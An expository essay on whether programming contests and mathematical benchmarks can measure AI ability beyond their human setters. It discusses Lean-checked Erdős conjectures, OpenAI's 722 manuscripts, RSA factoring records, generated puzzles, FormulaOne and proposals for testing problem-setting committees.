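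Requiring proofs in Lean also adds difficulty that has little to do with mathematical insight. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model on a $300 budget could find a proof like that and still score zero. The zeros in FrontierMath Erdős therefore measure performance on the combined task of finding a proof and formalising it.

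Referees can read an ordinary proof and judge whether it is new as well as correct. The First Proof project used referees to judge answers to research problems that its contributors had solved but not published. In the second round, thirty experts judged 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer. But the organisers have to find referees again for each new system. The contributors already had proofs, so they knew that every problem was solvable, but this also meant that the problems were still set by people who knew the answers, as in a contest.

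### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said of that manuscript in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

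If the proofs are right, they show far more ability than any contest score could. But OpenAI published many of them before anyone outside the company had checked them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, where one would expect such a mistake to get through.

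Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding the errors will be slow. First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, and at that rate 722 manuscripts would need about 550. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

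A Lean proof doesn't remove this work, because the proof the computer checked may not be the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen believes the code solves the problem by a different argument. So the theorem probably holds, but no computer has checked the proof that readers of the paper have been studying.

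An even slower case began on 26 October, when OpenAI claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, the claim is weak evidence of what AI can do.

Measuring a model is easier than certifying its theorems, though. A mathematician who wants to build on a result needs that particular proof to be right, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often the model is right. If 40 manuscripts were drawn at random and properly refereed, and 36 were correct, the estimated share of correct manuscripts would be about 90%, give or take nine percentage points. The other 682 would not need to be refereed for this purpose.

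The missing failures are a bigger obstacle. Tao has complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures, and OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving the approximate number of problems it tried. It published 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or about 9%, but that figure is rough because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. It didn't list the problems that the model failed to solve, and Sutherland thinks it should. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the 4,000 were mostly famous questions or mostly obscure ones. Some mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions, because they are so specific. If it did, those questions were unsolved only because nobody had tried to answer them.

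Bloom's list partly fills the gap. He chose his 68 conjectures, and Epoch AI stated them in Lean, before OpenAI released anything in October, so OpenAI can't have influenced the choice by knowing which ones its model would solve. A quarter of them had been solved by the end of the month, which is better evidence than the size of the release. This fraction isn't a score for OpenAI's model, because Epoch AI's count includes solutions from other sources, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which of the 68 it tried or what it spent on each.

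### Open problems about algorithms

The closest replacement for programming contests would be a set of open problems about algorithms. Researchers already keep such lists for their own use. Nie and colleagues mention one on sublinear algorithms, which read only part of their input, as an example of the research-level questions that UQ doesn't claim to represent.

Several of OpenAI's claims are in this area. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes results on the complexity of arithmetic circuits and on cryptography. In the October manuscripts, the company claims faster ways to multiply integers and matrices, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well any fast program can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. On 26 October, it added a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption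 about how slow every exact method for a particular hard problem must be.

An automatic contest judge couldn't have marked these results. Matrix multiplication looks like an ordinary contest problem, in which a program must quickly compute the product of two *n* by *n* tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and OpenAI's model is said to have found one whose steps grow like *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. For *n* = 10,000, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion, before constant factors. But the constant factors are apparently so large that thezvi knows of no case in which the new method is faster in practice. A judge that timed both programs on inputs of a practical size would score the textbook method higher. The new method's advantage is a theorem about growth rates, which Lean or a referee would have to check.

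Some questions about algorithms avoid this difficulty because their answers are small enough for a program to check. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices (tables of numbers) with seven multiplications instead of the textbook method's eight. A program can confirm this instantly by expanding the formulas. The same method, applied repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices, multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.81</sup> steps. A committee could ask for a better scheme for some other small size without having one itself, and use a program to check the answers.

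## Problems built from a hidden answer and problems set by machines

A committee that asks for a better way to multiply small matrices doesn't know whether one exists. It can make sure a problem has an answer by choosing the answer first. A problem made this way is called a planted problem. Suppose a setter multiplies the primes 23 and 79, publishes the product, 1817, and asks for its two prime factors. The setter knows the answer without having to search for it, and can check a solver's answer with one multiplication. A solver who sees only 1817 has to search, for instance by dividing it by each prime in turn until the ninth, 23, goes in exactly.

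The gap in difficulty between setting and solving widens quickly as the primes get longer. An ordinary computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without looking for its factors, so it can find two 130-digit primes and multiply them in moments. Recovering those primes from their product by trial division would mean trying more than 10<sup>126</sup> primes.

### The RSA numbers

The encryption scheme RSA relies on this gap. In 1991, the company behind it began publishing products of two secret primes as a public challenge. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored one of them, the 260-digit RSA-260, on 3 September 2026. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints the number and both factors, so anyone can check the result.

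Lu used a known method, the general number field sieve. Its central idea also works on 1817:

1. Look for squares that leave a remainder with only small prime factors when divided by 1817. The square of 43 leaves 32, which is 2<sup>5</sup>, and the square of 47 leaves 392, which is 2<sup>3</sup> × 7<sup>2</sup>.
2. Combine remainders until their product is a square. Neither 32 nor 392 is a square, but 32 × 392 is 112<sup>2</sup>.
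3. Multiply 43 by 47 and divide by 1817, which leaves 204. Now 204<sup>2</sup> and 112<sup>2</sup> leave the same remainder, so 1817 divides their difference, which is (204 − 112) × (204 + 112), or 92 × 316.
4. Both 92 and 316 are smaller than 1817, so each must contain one of its factors. The largest number that divides both 92 and 1817 is 23, and for 316 and 1817 it is 79.

Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that in the real computation, the counterpart of step 1 produced about 13.85 billion relations, and the counterpart of step 2 involved a matrix with about 656 million rows. The work would have taken a single graphics processor (GPU) about 4,900 days, and Lu estimates that it cost roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped him write and tune the software.

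RSA-260 was the largest challenge number factored until later that month. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 in September with help from Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs. RSA-896 is named for its length in binary digits and has 270 decimal digits. Freedom Bunker gives no cost for the factorization.

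The challenge list goes up to RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. Cook estimates that breaking a key of that size would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost about four quadrillion dollars, or several decades of the world's economic output. With known methods and ordinary computers, nobody could have found the primes from the product, including the people who chose them. But anyone can check proposed factors against the product, so the setters could even have thrown the original factors away.

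In late November 2026, a rumour that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048 spread far enough for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency to start a review. According to Freedom Bunker, no lab has publicly claimed to have done it. A lab that had broken RSA-2048 could prove it by publishing one number of about 300 digits.

### What limits factoring as a test

A correct factor doesn't show how it was found. Lu first announced his result with a joke about pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently used no AI. But his technical account a few days later described the coding agents he had used.

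A score in digits also can't separate skill from money unless everyone gets the same budget. The previous record, RSA-250, took a team 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core) in 2020, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Thomé, a member of that team, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. Lu estimates that he cut the practical cost of sieving, the most expensive stage, about tenfold. If every ten digits triple the work, a tenfold saving on the whole job would add about twenty digits, and so would a budget ten times as large.

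RSA-2048 doesn't have this weakness, because no budget is large enough to factor it with known methods. An AI system that factored it on ordinary computers would almost certainly have found a much better method, which would be stronger evidence of ability than any contest score. Until that happens, every entrant scores zero. A setter can choose numbers of intermediate size, but the known method already works on those, and entrants can factor longer ones by buying more hardware.

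Factoring is also a narrow skill. A system could excel at it and still miss the minimax idea behind problem C in Baku. Hiding an answer also doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard. A setter who multiplies 83 by 97 gets 8051, which is 8100 − 49, or 90<sup>2</sup> − 7<sup>2</sup>. Anyone who notices this can write down the factors, 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, without a search. Serious setters avoid primes so close together, but nobody has proved that a shortcut for all large products is impossible.

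### Fresh puzzles from a generator

A program can also write the problems. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 tasks, from adding up lists to Sudoku. For each task, a program generates new instances from a random seed and a few settings, such as the size of the puzzle. The paper puts the number of possible instances at more than 10<sup>15</sup> per task. If a model had trained on a trillion of them, the chance that it had already seen a newly generated one would be about one in a thousand. The model could still have learned a general method for the task, which Srivastava and colleagues count as genuine learning.

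Their setup is still limited by the setters' ability, because their software solves each instance before it marks the model's answer. If a puzzle has several solutions, the software lists them all and accepts any one.

The ten tasks in the Hard Suite are easier than they sound. Srivastava and colleagues label the suite NP-complete, which would make all its problems NP-hard. But NP-hard problems are impractical to solve only when the cases are large, and these are small. One task asks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula with three to eight variables, so there are at most 256 combinations to try. Another, matrix chain multiplication, has a fast textbook method at any size.

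Srivastava and colleagues also shrink a puzzle when the answer would be too long for the model to write out. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, requires 255 moves with eight disks, and a model that knows the rule can still lose its place. In their comparison, which includes no models from 2026, GPT-5 had the best Hard Suite score, 71.68%, and its overall accuracy fell by 16.81% without tools. The scores show how reliably a model carries out a long procedure, but the setters' own software would score 100%.

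### FormulaOne and Courcelle's theorem

*FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem to guarantee that its problems have efficient solutions. The problems concern graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. In one, every point has a weight, and the program has to add up the weights of all sets of points that don't contain a certain four-point loop. The largest graph allowed in that problem has 94 points and therefore 2<sup>94</sup> sets of points, or about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, which is too many for the program to go through one by one.

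A simpler problem shows how to avoid the list. Take a row of points, each joined to the next, and count the sets that contain no two neighbours. A program can move along the row and remember only two numbers, the count of valid sets that include the latest point and the count of those that leave it out. When it reaches a new point:

- the number of sets that include the new point equals the old number that left out the previous one;
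- the number of sets that leave it out equals the sum of both old numbers.

The totals for one to five points are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. A row of 94 points takes 94 short steps. The program can discard most of what it has processed because only the latest point affects what it may add next.

Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that something similar is always possible for a large class of problems. The graph must be tree-like, so that a program can work through it with a window that shows only a few points at a time. The property must be expressible in monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about points, lines and sets of them, such as "no two points in the set are neighbours". The program then needs to remember only a fixed number of facts about the points that have left the window, however large the graph is, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

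Even with the theorem, finding a set of facts small enough for a practical program can be hard. The theorem's general construction can produce programs far too large to run. In one FormulaOne problem, a solution takes 15 interdependent steps of mathematical reasoning. So a setter could, in principle, pose a problem knowing that an efficient algorithm exists but without having a usable one.

Beniamini and colleagues made only partial use of this freedom. For each problem, they supplied a valid choice of facts to track, though not necessarily the best one, and used it to estimate running times. They therefore had at least the outline of a solution, but their marking depends less on it than a contest's would. On small graphs, their software finds the right answer by trying every set. On a large graph, it can divide the graph into windows in many different ways and check that the submitted program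 always gives the same answer. A wrong program could pass this second test by giving the same wrong answer each time, but it would also have to be right on all the small graphs.

An algorithm faster than the known one would earn no extra marks, even though for some of these problems it would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in complexity theory. (OpenAI's claimed disproof of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis would, if correct, refute the strong version too.) So FormulaOne has a maximum score, as a contest does, and a solver could outdo the setters without scoring any higher.

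In the first results, from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o3-Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved one of the 120 main problems, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved none. The models did much better on a separate set of 100 easier problems. The *FormulaOne* leaderboard, run by AAI, the company behind the benchmark, now divides the problems into Shallow, Deeper and Deepest tiers. In August 2025, 陳 reported in *性能提升仍有限！GPT-5、Grok 4、o3 Pro都零分 史上最難AI評測基準換「它」* that leading models scored 50% to 70% on the easiest tier, and that GPT-5, o3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all scored zero on the hardest.

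Those appear to be the latest published scores, but they are more than a year old, and AI's results on hard contest problems improved sharply within a few months in 2025. The scores therefore don't show that FormulaOne is beyond current systems.

### AI systems as setters

Language models can also write complete contest problems. The eight experienced setters interviewed for *AutoCode* all said that they often start from an existing problem and change some of its conditions. The AutoCode system does the same:

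1. It picks a Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating below 2200 at random.
2. A language model adds, removes or changes conditions to make a new problem. It also writes an efficient reference solution and a slow program that is very unlikely to be wrong.
3. The system generates test inputs, including every small case, large random cases, and cases designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. A separate program rejects inputs that break the rules of the problem.
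4. It runs both solutions and keeps the problem only if their answers agree wherever the slow program finishes in time.

The agreement test removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. It can still miss errors, because the same model writes both programs and could misread its own problem statement the same way twice. It also can't check the fast program on large inputs, where the slow one doesn't finish.

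Top competitive programmers then graded the problems and considered 61.6% good enough for training language models, but only 3.2% good enough for a contest at the level of the ICPC or IOI. Most of the problems combined familiar techniques or required complicated code, and few depended on a clever observation. The new problems were on average 334 rating points harder than the ones they came from. A problem that started just below 2200 would therefore end up at around 2530, far below 3000, the study's threshold for a very hard problem.

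The models were also poor judges of their own work. Their quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the human experts, while the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with each other. The two models compared, o3 and GPT-4o, agreed with each other about as closely as the experts did. A committee of such models could therefore agree on which problems to use and still choose ones that experienced setters would reject.

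These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Research on machine-made problems has continued. *X-Coder* (2026), for instance, trains AI for competitive programming on synthetic tasks, solutions and tests. Training problems only have to be correct and useful, but a test of the strongest systems also needs problems that those systems can't yet solve.

About 4.2% of AutoCode's problems were solvable but not solved by the model that wrote them. This can happen because a model can describe a task, and write a slow program for it, without finding the fast method. The models in Marro and colleagues' experiment showed a similar mismatch between their ability to set problems and their ability to solve them.

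In most cases, though, replacing the committee with a model means that the contest is limited by the model's ability instead. If the model has a correct reference solution to every problem, a full score shows that the entrant can solve what the model could already solve. That limit could still be above human ability if the model is better than any human setter. People would then have to trust the model's tests, or check a solution that none of them could have found.

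The 4.2% are a real but small exception. *AutoCode* counts these problems as solvable because other models or people can solve them. That approach works when a weaker model sets problems for a stronger one, but not when no model or person has solved the problem. In that case nobody knows whether a fast solution exists, and a score of zero may mean only that the problem was impossible.

Courcelle's theorem or a planted answer could provide the missing guarantee that a problem has a solution. A machine could generate new properties in the logic that FormulaOne uses, and each problem would have a solution whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even if the machine hadn't found a practical algorithm for it. Beniamini and colleagues describe their dataset as a first step towards an almost unlimited supply of such problems. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution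 will run within a contest's time limit. To set that limit, Beniamini and colleagues still used the solution outlines attached to their problems.

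## Where the views part and what the evidence says

People who disagree about contests mostly accept the same scores but differ on what the scores are evidence of. Much of that disagreement depends on facts that somebody could collect.

### From contest problems to unsolved ones

OpenAI's results from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict people who trust contests and expect a system that wins them to do well on unsolved problems too. The Decoder reports that Minaiev called the model that won the AtCoder algorithm final comparable to GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures in the fixed-budget run, while GPT-6 Astra solved two.

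Two against zero proves very little. Each model tried each conjecture once, which makes 136 attempts and two successes. If the successes had fallen on those attempts at random, the chance of both landing on Astra would have been

$$\frac{68}{136}\times\frac{67}{135}\approx 0.248$$

So two equally good models would produce this result about a quarter of the time, and a 2–0 result for one or the other about half the time.

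Astra's record on problems 74 and 126 is better evidence. In the tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The two official successes are the reason for looking at these problems, so it is safer to exclude those successes. That leaves five successes on problem 74 and three on problem 126, against one failure by Sol on each. If the two models were equally good at problem 74, there would be a one in six chance that the only failure in those six attempts was Sol's. The chance is one in four for problem 126, and one in 24, or about 4%, for both together. Astra is probably better at these two problems, although the extra attempts varied in budget and settings.

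But a gap between Astra and Sol is evidence against contests only if the two would do equally well in one, and nobody has published that comparison. "Comparable to GPT-5.6" also doesn't mean identical to Sol. The AtCoder system had a harness that scaled up its computation by an undisclosed amount, while Sol had $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. Sol wasn't short of computation compared with Astra, though, because its prices are about half of Astra's, so the same $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

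The two tasks also belong to different fields. An AtCoder entrant writes a program that a judge can run, while a model in the Erdős test writes a proof in Lean. Models can rank differently in the two fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first on its index of mathematical ability, but on its index for software engineering Astra scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Fable 5.1 scored zero on the 68 conjectures.

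A model with a zero on Bloom's list may still be able to solve open problems. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. He said he found it using Claude Fable 5, another of the models with a zero. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, both Sol and Fable have used their ordinary chat interfaces to prove that nonsofic groups exist, which is one of Astra's ten results.

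They did so after OpenAI had announced the result, so the question was already known to be solvable. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports a similar case. Two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem, and three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness. Models at about the level of the contest winners can therefore solve some unsolved problems. How often they can is much less clear, because people choose which successes to report.

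Ten attempts by Sol on each of problems 74 and 126 would cost at most $6,000 and would show whether Astra's lead on them is real. Linking such a lead to contest results would take more work. Someone would have to run a dozen models on a new contest and on a fixed list of open problems, with the same harness and budget, and check whether the models' ranking on one predicts their ranking on the other. The contest would have to be hard enough that the best models don't all get full marks.

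### What machines find hard

Setters judge a problem's difficulty by how well people do on it. If different things are hard for machines, setters can't tell how hard their contest is for a machine.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, asked olympiad medallists to label 584 contest problems by the kind of thinking they need. Some problems mainly need a known technique and some a long, careful derivation. Others depend on a single observation, as in this game on a row of red and blue cells:

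- Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white.
- Bob does the same, but needs at least one blue cell.
- The first player who can't move loses.

The player with more cells of their own colour wins. If the counts are equal, only the lengths of the alternating stretches matter. A contestant can work out values for short stretches by brute force and notice that, from length 100 on, the values repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about twenty lines.

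The models of early 2025 were much better at technique and derivation than at problems like this one. Most of them rated below 1500 on game theory, greedy and other observation-heavy problems, while people's ratings varied less from type to type. Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the code. It also had 45 more submissions that failed the problem's sample inputs, though unlike people, it couldn't run its programs before submitting them.

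*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from informatics olympiads. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-5 solved 72% of the implementation problems, 47% of the dynamic programming problems and 38% of the tree problems. The paper concludes that models struggle with problems that need creative observation or an intricate plan.

The two studies seem to disagree about dynamic programming, which was one of the best categories for the strongest model in LiveCodeBench Pro. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues adjust for the difficulty of each problem, while Zou and colleagues measure the share solved. In LiveCodeBench Pro, the average dynamic programming problem has a difficulty of 2431, compared with 1578 for the average "ad hoc" problem, which fits no standard method. If a model solves a low share of dynamic programming problems, that may only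 mean the problems are hard for everyone.

Ad hoc problems had the lowest average difficulty of any category in LiveCodeBench Pro, yet GPT-5 solved only 43% of the ad hoc problems in LiveOIBench. This is the clearest sign in either study that different problems were hard for machines and for people, but the two sets of problems come from different contests, and the 43% seems to be based on only 23 problems.

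The evidence on how submissions fail is also inconsistent. Zou and colleagues found that stronger models ran out of time or memory less often, but crashes didn't decline as much. They suspect strong models write riskier, more optimised code. In LiveCodeBench Pro, however, o3-mini almost never crashed.

Newer results show little difference between types of problem. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven categories. The percentages are consistent with 45 problems per category, of which the model solved between 27 and 31. Chance alone would produce at least that much variation. Its score on greedy problems, a weakness in 2025, was in the middle of the range. Difficulty mattered far more than type. The model solved 91% of the easy problems, 70% of the medium ones and 29% of the hard ones. However, none of the seven categories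 was ad hoc.

Models still have trouble with interactive problems, in which the program has to ask the judge for information and has a limited number of questions. Suppose the judge hides a row of eight zeros and ones, and the program must find the third zero. If it asks for the sum of the first four cells, it can work out how many zeros they contain and which half of the row to search next. Three such questions are enough. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 interactive problems and reports limited success even for the strongest models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most failures came from wrong algorithms, but many programs asked too many questions or broke the rules of the exchange. The interactive problems in LiveCodeBench Pro were also harder than average for people, so these results aren't quite evidence that machines find such problems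 harder than people do.

Problem C in Baku is better evidence of a difference. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model using only 3 billion parameters at a time solved ten of the twelve Baku problems after the event, including C, which no university team had solved. The model missed B and G, which nearly every team had also failed to solve (eight teams solved B and two solved G). On this contest, human difficulty predicted the model's failures fairly well, with C as a clear exception.

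The AtCoder final also weakens the findings of 2025. Its problems need a lot of thought and little code, which is roughly the type that the models in LiveCodeBench Pro were worst at. OpenAI's system solved all five, so that weakness was not permanent. Some problems, like C in Baku or D at AtCoder, still seem to differ in relative difficulty for people and AI systems, but a handful of problems can't show how common this is. Organisers could find out by publishing the minute at which each AI system solved each problem, as they already do for people, and comparing the order in which people and AI systems solved them over ten or twenty contests.

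### Ten hours, 760 GPUs and a committee's months

NVIDIA's system and the contestants at IOI 2026 had the same ten hours. Each contestant worked alone, while the system ran on up to 760 GPUs and so could have used as many as 7,600 GPU-hours.

It may have needed much less. Ficek and colleagues generated about 1,800 candidate programs for each of six problems. On the previous year's problems, their model wrote about 84,000 tokens per candidate. If the 2026 problems were similar, the candidates totaled about 910 million tokens. At the measured speed of 737 tokens a second per GPU, generating them would have taken about 340 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of the maximum. Much of the hardware was presumably there to finish each round quickly, because the next round had to wait for the judge's scores.

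Producing so many candidates can greatly improve a model's chances. If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand tries, 1,800 independent tries will include at least one about 83% of the time. At one in ten thousand, the chance drops to 16%, and a model that can never find the idea gains nothing. The system also has to recognise the right program, since it may submit only 50. The final score doesn't show whether the model was likely to write a correct program on a single try or would rarely have done so.

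An older case shows how much a rating can depend on the test set-up. Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a rating of 2116, with one attempt per problem and no tools. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal to run its code. When Zheng and colleagues tested the model at a lower reasoning effort, allowing ten attempts raised its rating from 1793 to 2334. They conjecture that most of the remaining gap came from the tools.

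Some comparisons put the machine at a disadvantage instead. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, GPT-5.5 gave a single answer to each IOI task at medium reasoning effort, while the contestants had the usual five hours and 50 submissions per task. GPT-5.5 had an advantage on only one of the three tasks, but the match was not fair, and the study itself says the comparison is not head-to-head.

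What counts as fair depends on the claim. Equal time and equal submissions are enough if the claim is that a system would have won the contest, because those are the limits in the rules, but the hardware has to count if the claim is that it programs more efficiently than a person. The number of submissions allowed can change the result. In Ficek and colleagues' tests on IOI 2025, their larger model averaged 344 points after the first ten submissions per problem and needed thirty to pass the gold threshold.

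The claim that a contest can't test AI beyond the setters' ability compares the entrant with a committee that had months to work. If ten setters spend 200 hours each on a contest, which is a guess, they have used 2,000 hours of expert work, and it is no longer obvious that the machine had more resources. The claim is also about which problems the machine can solve, not how fast it solves them, so someone who defends it can't object that the machine used too much computation. The objection about hardware therefore counts much more against the claim that AI is better than the contestants than against the claim that it has gone beyond the setters.

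Reporting scores at several budgets and giving some contestants extra time, as suggested for open-ended tasks, would make all these comparisons possible. Even a published limit can mislead, though. The software in the Erdős run used the wrong prices, so Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 left when the model had already spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards, but they couldn't know how Astra would have paced itself if the tool had shown the correct balance.

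### Setters without the solutions

Everyone in this dispute assumes something about whether a committee of problem setters could solve its own contest if its members saw only the problem statements, but that assumption is rarely tested.

The evidence so far is indirect. The Australian committee of 1988 reportedly could not solve a problem that eleven students solved, while Iwata sometimes beats the winners of AtCoder's heuristic contests. Zheng and colleagues say that a contest problem usually has a coordinator and at least two expert testers, who challenge the test data until it rejects every known faulty program. Their job is to make the judging reliable. A problem can pass this stage with no record of whether the testers found the solution themselves or how long they took.

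Time matters here because contests test two skills at once. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026), which describes a university course, separates the ability to solve a problem from the ability to solve it quickly while choosing between problems and watching the ranking. The distinction is useful, though the paper supports it only with teaching experience and has no data on students. A setter who retired from contests ten years ago may be slow but still able to solve every problem in the set, so a five-hour test would underrate them.

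A committee could run a better test during its normal preparations:

1. Each setter writes a problem and notes, before showing it to anyone, whether the idea began as a question or as a solution. One colleague checks the solution and takes no further part with that problem.
2. The other setters receive only the statement. They work alone, without AI or the internet, on a full set of problems that are new to them, for the length of the contest.
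3. They then have a month for whatever they haven't solved, and log their hours.
4. AI systems named in advance try the same problems before publication, at several fixed budgets.
5. The contest takes place as usual, which gives the contestants' times for comparison.

For each problem, the combination of results would bear directly on the dispute:

| Setters in contest time | Setters after a month | AI system in contest time | What it would suggest |
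|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it | – | Solves it | Nothing beyond the setters |
| Fail | Solve it | Solves it | Greater speed, but no greater range |
| Fail | Fail | Solves it | The system found what the author's colleagues could not |
| Fail | Solve it | Fails | The setters still have greater range, at that budget |

Only the result in the third row would count against the setters' ceiling, and it requires enough setters to try the problem. If ten setters fail on a problem, the chance that another setter of the same standard would solve it could still be as high as 26%, because ten people with that chance would all fail about one time in twenty. If thirty setters fail, that upper limit drops below 10%. One committee is unlikely to have thirty members to spare, so several committees would have to exchange problems.

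The author's note from the first step helps resolve the remaining doubt, which is whether the author could have solved the problem from the question alone. If the author started from the question and solved it, someone on the committee has already done what the contestants have to do. If the author started from the solution and every colleague failed to solve the problem, there is no evidence that anyone on the committee could have found that solution.

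The committee would also have to keep the problems that none of the other setters solved. In normal preparations it may well drop them as too hard, but they are the only ones that could show an AI system surpassing the committee. They needn't appear in the contest for AI systems to try them, since the author's reference solution and the test data would already exist.
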